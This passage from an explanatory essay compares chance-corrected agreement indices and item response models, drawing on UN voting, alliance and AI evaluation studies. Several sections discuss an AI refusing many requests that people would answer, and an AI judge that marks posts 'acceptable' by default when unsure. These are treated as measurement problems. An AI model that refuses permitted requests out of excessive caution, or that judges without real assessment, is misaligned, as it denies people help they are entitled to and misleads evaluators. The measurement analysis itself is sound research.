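In the invented example, kappa is 0.42 for Britain and the United States and −0.05 for Britain and China. Pi is 0.37 and −0.10 for the same pairs. Häge found the same pattern with the real alliances. Britain's scores with the United States and France stayed positive and fairly large, while its scores with China and the Soviet Union were negative for most of the Cold War.

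The figures for 1914 also become more believable. If an alliance of any kind counts as a yes, Germany and Russia each have four yeses among the 20 countries, counting themselves, and Italy is the only one they share. They differ on six countries, so the observed disagreement $D_o$ is 0.30, close to the 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 expected by chance. Pi and kappa are therefore both 0.06, while S is still 0.4.

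Correcting for chance doesn't help when an answer doesn't mean what it seems to mean. In 56 percent of the alliances in the dataset Miller uses, the members promise not to attack each other, and states often sign such promises because they distrust each other. Russia's alliances, for example, include a 1997 non-aggression pact with Ukraine. For this reason, Miller considers alliances poor evidence of shared preferences and thinks researchers use them mainly because the data exist.

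### Three pairs of states with the same disagreement

Häge compared the indices on three imaginary pairs of states. The states in each pair disagree on 40 percent of countries, and the pairs differ only in their base rates and pattern of answers.

| | Equal, balanced base rates | Alliances rare for both | Different base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of countries allied with X | 50% | 20% | 30% |
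| Share of countries allied with Y | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Allied with both | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Allied with neither | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Allied with X only | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Allied with Y only | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Observed disagreement | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Expected disagreement: S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected disagreement: pi | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Expected disagreement: kappa | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
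| **S** | **0.20** | **0.20** | **0.20** |
| **Pi** | **0.20** | **−0.25** | **0.20** |
| **Kappa** | **0.20** | **−0.25** | **0.31** |

When base rates are balanced, the expected disagreement is 50 percent under all three indices. The observed disagreement is slightly lower, at 40 percent, so each index equals 1 − 0.40/0.50, or 0.2.

Two states that are each allied with only 20 percent of countries can disagree on at most 40 percent, which happens when they have no ally in common. The states in the example have none in common, so their alliances are as different as possible, but S is still 0.2. Pi and kappa are −0.25 because the 40 percent disagreement exceeds the 32 percent expected by chance.

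When one state has alliances with 30 percent of countries and the other with 70 percent, they have to disagree on at least 40 percent. In this example, every ally of the less active state is also an ally of the more active one, so they disagree on exactly 40 percent. Kappa rises to 0.31. Pi stays at 0.2 because the average of 30 and 70 percent is 50 percent, the same as in the balanced case.

Whether kappa's higher score is justified depends on why the base rates differ. Häge argued in 2011 that alliances take substantial resources, and that a small state may have few of them because it has little to offer. Luxembourg can't send an army to defend Bolivia, whether or not the two want the same things. For alliances, Häge therefore recommended kappa, which does not count a difference in base rates as disagreement. At the UN, a government can vote no about as easily as yes, so one that votes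 no more often presumably objects to more, and Häge recommended pi for votes for that reason.

Five years later, Häge and Hug preferred kappa for votes as well. How often a government votes no also depends on what the UN General Assembly discusses. In a year with many resolutions on the Middle East, the United States and France may vote differently more often than usual, though neither has changed its mind. Pi would count some of those differences as a loss of similarity. Kappa allows for the possibility that the agenda pushed the two base rates apart. Both arguments seem sound, and the base rates alone can't show how much of the difference between them comes from the agenda and how much from the governments. Miller recommends kappa first and pi second, and either one over S or tau-b.

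The indices also work with three answers. Häge and Hug illustrate this with the same invented superpower votes that they used to show the effect of dropping consensus decisions. The United States votes yes on 70 percent of resolutions, abstains on 20 percent and votes no on 10 percent, while the Soviet Union does so on 50, 20 and 30 percent. With consensus decisions kept, disagreement is 0.40, and five assumptions about chance lead to these scores:

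| Assumed base rates | Expected disagreement | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes half the time, no half the time, no abstentions (S) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| All three answers equally common | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| The average of all states in the example | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| The average of the two states (pi) | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Each state's own rates (kappa) | 0.42 | 0.05 |

A reader who saw only S would think the superpowers had slightly more in common than not. The other scores range from barely positive to zero. The assumption behind S is hard to defend here, because governments do abstain, and they vote yes far more often than no.

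Chance correction also reduces the effect of consensus decisions, but doesn't remove it. Suppose again that two states agree on 50 of 100 contested resolutions, and that each votes yes on half of them. Chance alone predicts that much agreement, so kappa is 0. Counting 200 consensus resolutions as agreement raises kappa to 0.40 and the agreement rate to 83 percent. Counting 300 raises them to 0.43 and 88 percent. With more consensus resolutions, the agreement rate approaches 100 percent, but kappa never rises above 0.5. The choice to count consensus decisions therefore affects kappa too, though the next few hundred affect it much less than they affect the raw rate.

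### Does similarity prevent war?

S raises some pairs' scores more than others, so researchers who compare pairs can't ignore the problem. Häge found that, across all states, S scores for both alliances and UN votes bunch towards the upper end of the scale, while pi and kappa scores centre on zero. Using pi or kappa instead of S also changes the order of the pairs, as Britain's scores show, and can change a study's conclusions.

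Erik Gartzke's "The Capitalist Peace" (2007) tried to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Gartzke credited economic development, open capital markets and compatible foreign policy preferences, and found that democracy had no separate effect once a statistical model included the economic variables. Gartzke nevertheless left preference similarity out of the model of how wars begin, saying it was not statistically significant there. Häge put it back in, using UN votes and about 160,000 observations of pairs of states since the Second World War.

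| Similarity index in the model | Effect of similarity on war | Effect of the higher democracy score | Effect of income between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gartzke's model) | | −0.008 | −0.419* |
| Gartzke's S | 2.386* | 0.067* | −0.312 |
| Pi | 1.193 | 0.026 | −0.362 |
| Kappa | −0.078 | −0.009 | −0.418* |

A positive number means that war is more likely, and an asterisk marks results significant at the five percent level. The last column shows how far higher incomes reduce the extra danger of war from sharing a border.

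With S in the model, states that vote alike are more likely to go to war. A 0.1 increase in S is associated with about 27 percent higher odds of war. The higher of the two states' democracy scores also becomes significant, which contradicts Gartzke's main claim. The effect of income between neighbours stops being significant. Häge recalculated S in two other ways and got the same pattern. With pi or kappa, neither similarity nor democracy has a significant effect.

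Häge takes the results with pi and kappa as support for Gartzke. They do support the claim that democracy has no separate effect, although the income result returns only with kappa. They don't support the idea that compatible preferences prevent war. With kappa, the estimated effect of similarity is almost zero, and the other results barely differ from those of the model with no similarity index. The models with S fit the record of wars better than the model with kappa. S seems to capture something about UN voting that is related to war, but it is very unlikely to be friendship.

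The online supplement to *Choice or Circumstance?* repeats two more studies of international conflict that used alliance data. In 2008 Idean Salehyan found that refugee flows make armed disputes between states more likely and that similar alliances make them less likely. The estimated effect of similarity was about −0.4 with S, −0.05 with pi and −0.03 with kappa, and only the result with S was significant. One of the refugee effects also lost its significance. But this comparison changes both the index and the weighting, because Salehyan's S weighted countries by capability and Häge's pi and kappa did not. In Mark Crescenzi's 2007 study of states' reputations, switching the index changed none of the conclusions.

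Researchers no longer have to calculate the indices themselves to make such checks. Häge's *Chance-Corrected Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity (FPSIM Version 2) Data* provides S, pi and kappa for all pairs of states, covering alliances from 1816 to 2012 and UN votes from 1946 to 2015.

### Does voting with the United States bring aid?

The choice of index also affects the link Alesina and Dollar reported between UN votes and American aid. The table shows how much, using Häge and Hug's estimates for five versions of the voting measure. These estimates are on different scales, so the table divides each by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A result above about 2 or below about −2 counts as statistically significant.

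| Votes counted | Measure | Estimated effect divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded votes | Raw agreement | 3.0 |
| Recorded votes | S | −1.6 |
| Recorded votes | Kappa | 0.8 |
| Recorded votes and consensus decisions | S | 1.9 |
| Recorded votes and consensus decisions | Kappa | 2.6 |

Had Alesina and Dollar used S, then, they would have concluded that voting with the United States made no difference to its aid.

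Some of this variation has nothing to do with correcting for chance. S is a rescaling of raw agreement, so the two should lead to the same conclusion on the same votes, but here they point in opposite directions. Häge and Hug attribute the mismatch to different data. They took raw agreement from Alesina and Dollar's data but calculated S and kappa from a new collection of votes on resolutions. S and kappa also differ less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest, because S only just misses the threshold when consensus decisions are included. Adding those decisions changes the result for S more than switching from S to kappa does.

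Häge and Hug conclude that there is "very little evidence, if any" that votes in the UN General Assembly affect aid. They base this partly on the disappearance of the link between voting with Japan and total aid, and partly on a further test, in which Alesina and Dollar's results did not hold up when Häge and Hug used only the decisions that the US State Department considered important. Their conclusion seems a little too strong for American aid, since its link with voting survives in the version they think best. But that link is fragile, because it survives only when they both use kappa and count consensus decisions.

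## When does correcting for chance mislead?

Medical researchers were unhappy with kappa two decades before Häge recommended it to scholars of international relations. In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti pointed out that two judges can agree on nearly everything and still get a kappa close to zero. This *kappa paradox* has led many researchers to distrust or replace the index. Part of the distrust comes from expecting kappa to measure something it doesn't, but other objections are harder to dismiss, especially when two judges have different base rates or most items are consensus items.

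### High agreement and a kappa near zero

Each pair of judges in this table agrees on 90 of 100 items. The second and third pairs are among the cases Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) use to compare agreement indices in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

| | Balanced answers | Mostly yes | Almost all yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
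| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.05 |

The judges in the last column agree on 90 of 100 items, yet they do slightly worse than chance. Each judge says no five times, never to the same item as the other, and with those base rates they couldn't have agreed on fewer than 90 items. Their agreement is as low as it can be, so a kappa near zero seems reasonable. *Choice or Circumstance?* notes that statisticians usually blame kappa for such results. Häge instead blames the raw agreement rate, which is 90 percent whether or not the judges could have agreed less.

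Häge's reading seems right to me but incomplete, because a kappa of −0.05 is weak evidence about these judges. If the second judge changed one answer from yes to no, so that the two agreed on a single no, kappa would rise from −0.05 to 0.13. The same change in the balanced column would move it from 0.80 to 0.82. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that kappa becomes "precarious" when some answers are much more common than others, because its standard error is then typically large. A kappa near zero on such a set may mean that the judges' answers are unrelated, or that the set has too few noes to tell.

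Kappa is also a relative measure, though many of its users have a question that calls for an absolute one. De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, illustrate the difference with a set of scales. An error of half a kilogram hardly matters for telling adults apart by weight, but it is large for newborn babies, though the scales are equally accurate in both cases. An absolute measure gives the size of the error, while a relative measure compares it with the differences between the people being weighed. A doctor who wants to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis needs an absolute measure. Relative measures like kappa suit researchers studying whether a test can tell sick people from healthy ones.

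De Vet and colleagues illustrate this with two rheumatologists who look for worsening joint damage in 46 pairs of X-rays. The figures are invented to resemble those of a real study. The rheumatologists agree on 38 pairs whether or not they know which X-ray came first. But kappa is 0.45 when they know the order and 0.63 when they don't, because they see damage getting worse in 80 percent of patients in the first case and only 37 percent in the second.

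Instead of choosing between the agreement rate and kappa, de Vet and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each answer. If both judges say yes on $a$ items, both say no on $d$, and they differ on $b + c$, then

$$\text{agreement on yes} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} \qquad \text{agreement on no} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

The first figure estimates how likely one judge is to say yes when the other has. For the rheumatologists who know the order, agreement is 89 percent on "worse" and 56 percent on "not worse". For the judges who say yes to almost everything, it is 95 percent on yes and zero on no, so they reliably agree on the common answer but never on the rare one. Cicchetti and Feinstein had suggested reporting the same two figures, which explain the paradox better than any single index does.

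### Do PABAK and AC1 solve the problem?

In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin separated two effects on kappa. *Prevalence* is how far one shared answer outnumbers the other, and *bias* is the difference between the judges' base rates. With $n$ items, their indices are

$$PI = \frac{a-d}{n} \qquad BI = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

and the agreement that kappa assumes by chance is

$$P_e = \frac{1 + PI^2 - BI^2}{2}$$

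For a given agreement rate, then, prevalence lowers kappa and bias raises it. Byrt and colleagues proposed an index that removes both effects, the *prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa*, or PABAK. Setting PI and BI to zero makes $P_e$ one half, which leaves

$$\text{PABAK} = 2P_o - 1$$

On yes-or-no data, PABAK is the same as the S score. Medical researchers had adopted this formula to correct kappa, and Häge later wanted to replace it with kappa. Warrens also lists it as an index that Hamann published in 1961. PABAK is 0.80 for all three pairs in the table because they have the same agreement rate. Byrt and colleagues also advised researchers to report prevalence and bias alongside kappa, which would tell readers more, but Shankar and Bangdiwala observe that researchers often don't report several indices.

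Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposes a more ambitious alternative based on a different idea of chance. Gwet assumes that judges give the right answer when they know it and flip a fair coin when they don't. Two judges can then agree by chance only if at least one is guessing, in which case they agree half the time.

The difficulty is that nobody can see which answers were guesses. Gwet estimates the share of items with a guess as $4\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two base rates. This is 1 when yes and no are equally common and close to 0 when nearly all answers are the same. The reasoning is that coin flips produce about as many yeses as noes, so a very uneven split suggests that the judges rarely guessed. Multiplying by one half gives the chance agreement for Gwet's index, AC1:

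$$P_e = 2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) \qquad AC_1 = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

This $P_e$ equals the expected *disagreement* in Scott's pi. As one answer becomes more common, chance agreement rises towards 100 percent under pi and falls towards zero under AC1, so the two indices diverge sharply on lopsided data. In one of Gwet's examples, two judges agree on 118 of 125 people, always on the same answer, and pi is −0.03 while AC1 is 0.94. Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to treating AC1 as an improved kappa because the two compare agreement with entirely different baselines.

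Whether Gwet's idea of chance is believable depends on how judges guess. The last row of this table covers the two moderators who approve 95 percent of posts without reading any.

| Pair of judges | Agreement rate | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answers | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Almost all yes | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Moderators who read nothing | 90.5% | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

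The moderators get an AC1 of 0.90 without reading a word, because their guesses favor one answer. An AI judge could easily do the same if its training had made "acceptable" its usual answer whenever it was unsure. AC1 can't detect this because, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, its estimate of chance agreement never exceeds 50 percent, even if some judges answer entirely at random.

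Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another index, the B-statistic, which divides the sum of the squares of $a$ and $d$ by the sum of the products of the judges' totals for each answer. They see it as an advantage that the index stays close to the agreement rate when nearly all answers are alike. But staying that close gives it the same weakness as the agreement rate, and the moderators who read nothing would score 0.90 on it too.

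### What if an AI refuses more often than people would?

Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox, concerning bias, in which kappa can be higher for judges whose base rates are further apart. Shankar and Bangdiwala give two examples in which the judges agree on 60 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.13 when one judge says yes to 60 items and the other to 70, but 0.26 when one says yes to 60 and the other to 30.

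Häge and Hug welcome this effect, since the UN's agenda can push base rates apart. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, call the same property "highly undesirable" and use pi. They compared several ways of grading AI models' answers to exam questions. A grader's base rate is the share of answers it marks as correct, which is also its estimate of how good the model is, so a base rate that is too high is a grading failure. On a set of mathematics problems, the usual multiple-choice format agreed poorly with the true grades (pi was 0.26), and 85 percent of its errors gave credit to a model that couldn't produce the right answer unaided. Kappa would have penalized such errors less than pi did.

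The two positions are compatible because a difference in base rates means different things in the two settings. When an AI decides which requests to refuse, the difference may be what a researcher wants to measure. For example, if people would refuse 10 of 100 requests, the researcher may want to know whether the AI would refuse more or fewer.

| What the AI refuses | Agreement rate | Kappa | Pi |
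|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests, 8 of which people would refuse | 96% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 40 requests, including all 10 that people would refuse | 70% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Everything | 10% | 0.00 | −0.82 |
| Nothing | 90% | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The AI in the second row differs from people only in refusing 30 requests they would answer. It seems to share their view of which requests are worst but to have a much lower threshold for refusing. Kappa's chance correction uses the AI's own high refusal rate, which gives an expected disagreement of 42 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for pi. Kappa is therefore higher than pi and doesn't fully reflect the AI's excessive caution.

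The bottom two rows are the extreme case. Kappa is zero both for an AI that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing, because neither distinguishes between requests. But the first would turn away 90 people with reasonable requests, while the second would help 10 people it shouldn't. Pi clearly separates these AIs but doesn't show which way an AI errs, so researchers should report the two refusal rates whichever index they choose.

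An AI can refuse more often than people do without having different preferences. The test might contain an unusual number of medical questions, on which the AI has instructions to be careful, or the people might have judged the requests under looser guidelines. In such cases, Häge and Hug's argument for kappa has some force. But AI researchers, unlike scholars of the UN, can change the mix of requests or the instructions and run the test again. If the AI still refuses far more often than people would, the gap probably reflects how it weighs caution against helpfulness. Until someone has checked this, pi seems the better default for refusals.

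### Why can't kappas from different tests be ranked?

Suppose two judges each give the right answer 95 percent of the time, whether that answer is yes or no, and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 0.95 × 0.95 of the items and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, so they agree on 90.5 percent of items, whatever share of the right answers is yes. Gwet uses this kind of model to work out how the indices change with that share.

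| Items whose right answer is yes | Agreement rate | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 |

The judges are equally accurate in every row, but their kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.14. A less accurate pair of judges can therefore get a higher kappa than a more accurate pair. Two judges who are each right 90 percent of the time would have a kappa of 0.64 on the balanced test, higher than the 0.61 that the more accurate pair gets when one item in ten is a yes.

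*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* discussed kappa's strong dependence on true prevalence in 1988. The problem arises easily in AI testing because developers often have reason to include a much higher proportion of harmful examples than users would send. If half the posts in a moderation test are harmful but only one in a hundred is in real use, a kappa of 0.81 on the test could fall to 0.14 in practice, with no change in the AI or the people it is compared with.

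The lower figure is correct, though. When only one item in a hundred is a true yes, most yeses are false alarms, and when one judge says yes, the other agrees only 19 percent of the time. The raw agreement rate of 90.5 percent doesn't show this. Kappa describes a pair of judges on a particular set of items, and it can fairly compare two AIs that judged the same items alongside the same people. Even then, if the AIs say yes at different rates, kappa subtracts a different amount of chance agreement for each.

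The same dependence makes fixed labels unsafe. In 1977 Landis and Koch proposed a scale that researchers still use to put kappa into words. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the full list:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

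Landis and Koch admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. On their scale, the judges who are right 95 percent of the time have "almost perfect", "substantial" or "slight" agreement, depending on the test. The label also depends on the index. For the judges who say yes to almost everything, kappa is "poor" but AC1 would be "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the labels for AC1, since its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

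A label such as "substantial" also doesn't reflect what the judgments are for. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth marks in baby teeth, notes that reliability regarded as good in psychology or sociology might be unacceptable in medicine or forensic work. Similarly, "substantial" agreement with people may be enough for an AI that recommends films but far too little for one that decides which threats of violence to report to the police.

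### What is agreement on consensus items worth?

The most serious objection to chance correction is that it can give an AI almost no credit for sharing the preferences that matter most. Suppose a test describes 1,000 atrocities, people call every one of them wrong, and an AI agrees on 999. Since people always give the same answer, the agreement expected by chance equals the AI's own rate of saying "wrong", which is 99.9 percent. Its kappa is therefore zero. An AI that condemned only ten of the atrocities would also have a kappa of zero, although anyone using these AIs would want to know which was which. For an AI that condemned all 1,000, kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

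Defenders of chance correction can reply that the test doesn't show much about the first AI either, because a broken program that prints "wrong" for every question would get a perfect agreement rate. For UN votes, the correction also gives consensus decisions less weight, which Häge and Hug consider desirable if governments sometimes go along with them reluctantly. But that argument doesn't apply to atrocities, because people who condemn torture don't usually do so reluctantly.

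Adding harmless acts that nearly everyone will call fine, such as lending a neighbour a ladder, catches the broken program but creates a new problem for kappa. The three AIs introduced at the start all matched people on 99 percent of 900 consensus items but differed widely on 100 contested ones. The table gives their kappas for two versions of that test. In the first, the consensus answer is always "wrong". In the second, it is "wrong" for half the consensus items and "fine" for the rest. In both, the majority calls half the contested items "wrong" and half "fine".

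| AI | Contested items matched | Agreement rate | Kappa if all consensus answers are "wrong" | Kappa if half are "wrong" and half "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 of 100 | 98.6% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| B | 50 of 100 | 94.1% | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| C | 20 of 100 | 91.1% | 0.14 | 0.82 |

In the first version, kappa separates the three AIs well because it counts most of their agreement on the consensus items as chance. In the second, it counts almost all of that agreement, and C gets an "almost perfect" score even though it disagrees with most people on four out of five contested items. Kappa's correction for chance depends on how often each answer occurs across the whole test, not on whether people agree about any particular item. A researcher could produce the same shift by rewording half the consensus questions from "Is this wrong?" to "Is this acceptable?" Computing baselines item by item would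 avoid this.

Kappa exposes C only by discounting the consensus items, so it can't give proper weight to both kinds of item at once. Scoring them separately makes more sense. For the consensus items, the raw agreement rate is more useful than kappa, provided that the test includes items with each answer and someone reads every failure. An AI that approves of a single case of torture may be more worrying than one that disagrees with most people about assisted dying, and an index that counts every item equally won't show that.

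## Can preferences be separated from the questions that happen to be asked?

Kappa can't show whether a government often votes no because it objects to most things or because of that year's agenda. An *item response model* is meant to separate these explanations by estimating the judges' positions and the items' properties together. Such models come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat an easy paper with those who sat a hard one. Political scientists use them to place legislators, court judges and governments on a scale of preferences.

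### From a vote to a position

Imagine that preferences on some subject lie along a line, say from left to right. Each judge has an *ideal point* θ, the position on the line that it would like best. A vote offers a choice between a proposal at point $y$ and the status quo at point $s$. If a judge's dislike of an outcome grows with the square of its distance from θ, the strength of its preference for the proposal is

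$$(\theta - s)^2 - (\theta - y)^2 = 2(y-s)\left(\theta - \frac{y+s}{2}\right)$$

A judge halfway between the proposal and the status quo is indifferent. This halfway point is the item's *location*, $b$. The factor $2(y-s)$ is its *discrimination*, $a$, which is larger when the proposal would change more. Real judges aren't perfectly predictable, so the *two-parameter model* turns the preference into a probability:

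$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Reward models use the same curve, with the difference between two scores in place of $a(\theta - b)$. A judge at the item's location says yes half the time. For a judge one unit to the right, the chance of a yes is 62 percent when $a$ is 0.5 and 88 percent when $a$ is 2. When $a$ is zero, the judge's position does not affect its answer. When $a$ is negative, judges further to the left are more likely to say yes.

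The researcher sees only the answers, so software looks for the positions, locations and discriminations that make those answers most probable. A resolution's location comes from how all the members voted on it, so one government's unusual vote changes the estimated position of that government much more than the estimated location of the resolution.

The answers don't determine the scale, though. Adding five to every position and every location leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the scale has no natural origin or unit, so researchers must choose both, for example by setting the average position to zero. An ideal point of 1.5 can therefore be interpreted only relative to the others.

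To handle abstentions, the model gives each resolution two cutoffs, $c_1 < c_2$, instead of one location. With σ for the curve above,

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(a\theta - c_2) \qquad P(\text{no}) = 1 - \sigma(a\theta - c_1)$$

and the remaining probability goes to abstaining. Take a resolution with a discrimination of 2 and cutoffs at −1 and 1. A government at 0 votes yes 27 percent of the time, abstains 46 percent and votes no 27 percent. For a government at 1, the figures are 73, 22 and 5 percent. The US State Department has to decide in advance that an abstention is worth half an agreement. Here the votes themselves determine how close an abstention is to a yes, and the answer can differ from one resolution to the next.

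### How much does one item reveal?

An item reveals a judge's position if the chance of a yes changes sharply with position. In the two-parameter model, the slope of the curve is $aP(1-P)$, and the random variation in a single answer is $P(1-P)$. Dividing the square of the slope by the variation gives the *item information*:

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of a judge's estimated position is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows how many items are needed to reduce the standard error to 0.5 when every item has a discrimination of 1.

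| Chance that the judge says yes | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 25 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 84 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 404 |

An item that 99 percent of people answer alike provides about 1/25 as much information as one that splits them evenly. In the thousand-question test of three AIs, the 100 contested items, a tenth of the test, would provide about three quarters of the information. An agreement rate weights every item equally, while an item response model weights each item in proportion to how much it reveals about differences between judges.

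The information an item provides also depends on the judge's location. Suppose an item's location is −4.6 and its discrimination is 1. Nearly all judges around 0 will say yes, so the item can't distinguish them, but a judge at −4.6 would say yes only half the time. A question about torturing a pet for fun is useless for ranking ordinary people but very useful for finding someone whose values are far from theirs. Likewise, the UN resolutions of late 2025 that passed with four or fewer votes against reveal little about most governments but more about the few that objected.

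The effect is large in practice. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) picked the most informative half of a set of arithmetic problems for weak language models and again for strong ones. The overlap it reports implies that only about 38 percent of the problems picked for weak models were also picked for strong ones, compared with about 50 percent if both halves had been picked at random. An evaluation that keeps only the items on which people divide therefore suits AIs whose preferences lie within the human range, but could fail to detect an AI whose preferences lie outside it.

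### Two governments that never move

Suppose government X is at −1, government Y is at +1, and every resolution has a discrimination of 2. In the first year, all the resolutions are located at 0. X votes yes 12 percent of the time and Y 88 percent, so they agree on only 21 percent of them. In the second year, the resolutions are located either at −3, where both governments almost always vote yes, or at 3, where both almost always vote no, so they agree 98 percent of the time. The change in agenda alone raises their agreement rate.

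| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolutions located at 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Resolutions located at −3 | 40 | 20 |
| Resolutions located at 3 | 40 | 20 |
| Expected agreement rate | 83% | 52% |
| S | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Positions of X and Y | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

Anyone who reads the agreement rate as a measure of shared preferences would conclude that X's and Y's preferences had diverged. Kappa doesn't help much, because changes in their base rates don't account for the new disagreements. An item response model with the correct locations for the resolutions would estimate the same positions for X and Y in both years. X supports about 12 percent of the resolutions at 0 whether there are 20 or 60 of them, so the extra votes only make the estimate more precise.

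The example assumes that a location of 0 means the same thing in both years. A researcher who estimates each year separately can't assume this. If every government moved one unit to the right and the sponsors moved their texts by the same amount, the votes would be the same as if nobody had moved.

### Bridges between years

Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, dealt with this by using resolutions that the General Assembly passes repeatedly. They estimated an ideal point for every state from 1946 to 2012 with a model of yes, abstain and no votes, and used plagiarism-detection software to find resolutions that recurred with almost the same text. The model treats each such *bridge item* as the same question in both years, with the same relation between a state's position and its vote, so it attributes any change in the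 votes on that item to the states rather than to the question.

Suppose ten resolutions, each located at 0 with a discrimination of 2, are voted on again unchanged a year later. If a government supported nine of them the first time and five the second, its estimated position moves from about 1.1 to 0. If it supports nine both times but disagrees more often with its allies on the rest of the agenda, the model attributes the extra disagreement to the new resolutions.

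Bailey and his colleagues interpret a state's position on their single scale as its attitude to the US-led liberal international order. They report that their estimates are less sensitive to shifts in the agenda than existing measures of voting similarity, including S, and better at separating real changes in foreign policy from noise. The choice of measure affected conclusions about whether democracies are less likely to fight each other, as it did with Häge's chance correction.

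The distinction between a new agenda and new preferences matters for the claim that the United States has become isolated. In 2004 Erik Voeten estimated ideal points from votes the United States considered important. According to Mesquita, Martins and Seabra's *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (2022), he found that the gap between the United States and other countries had widened. Because the method gives each resolution its own location, a year with more texts that isolate the United States doesn't widen the gap by itself. A wider gap means that the United States and the others now divide over the kind of texts they would once have voted on alike.

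This is better evidence of diverging preferences than a falling agreement rate, but a gap doesn't show which side moved. Washington, one of the parties, also chooses which votes count as important, so a change in what it cares about could change which disagreements the scale measures.

Results can depend heavily on which votes are in the data. In 2020 Mosler and Potrafke used Bailey and colleagues' estimates to study whether Western countries moved away from the United States under Donald Trump. They controlled for the mix of topics and found that the distance grew by 0.14. Fjelstul and colleagues later re-estimated the ideal points with the same code but their own, more complete voting data. The increase shrank to 0.05 and was no longer significant at the five percent level.

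Their re-estimation also shows why a high correlation isn't enough. Within each session, the old and new ideal points correlate almost perfectly, so they rank the states in nearly the same order. But a state at 0 on the original scale is at −1.08 on the new one in the first session and at 0.18 in the 68th. A government that seems not to have moved in 60 years on the original scale has therefore moved by more than a unit on the new one. Fjelstul and colleagues add that the simulations behind their estimates showed no sign of convergence, meaning the results hadn't stabilized, so some of the difference between the two sets may come from the estimation rather than the votes.

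Clark and Dolan had found that the World Bank attaches more conditions to loans for countries whose preferences are further from those of the United States. With the new estimates, in the simplest version of the analysis, the effect of this distance on the number of conditions fell by half and was no longer statistically significant, but its effect on the number of policy areas the conditions covered grew.

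### What a single scale leaves out

A state's views on nuclear weapons, development aid and Palestine may not all lie along one line. If they don't, two governments can share an ideal point and still want different things. *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) found a stable second dimension only from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, when it reflected the conflict between the rich North and the poor South. Before and after that period, a second dimension was sometimes important, but its meaning kept changing. Bailey and Voeten conclude that using one dimension loses little for most purposes, although researchers interested in the Middle East, human rights or arms control might do better with estimates made for that subject.

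They attribute much of the North–South dimension to the power of the Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77, two alliances of developing countries, to set the agenda. So the agenda can affect which dimensions researchers find. An item response model can account for having many or few questions at each point along a dimension, but it can't recover a disagreement that nobody put to a vote.

Häge and Hug are more concerned about the bridges. The method assumes that a government whose preferences haven't changed will vote the same way on a repeated resolution, even if the world has changed. But a call for peace talks could take on a different meaning once one of two sides that had been willing to negotiate has won the war. If a bridge resolution changes meaning, the change will appear in the model's estimates as a shift in the states' preferences. Häge and Hug cite two studies of American politics,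 by Jessee and by Lewis and Tausanovitch, which found that the assumptions behind similar methods are almost never met.

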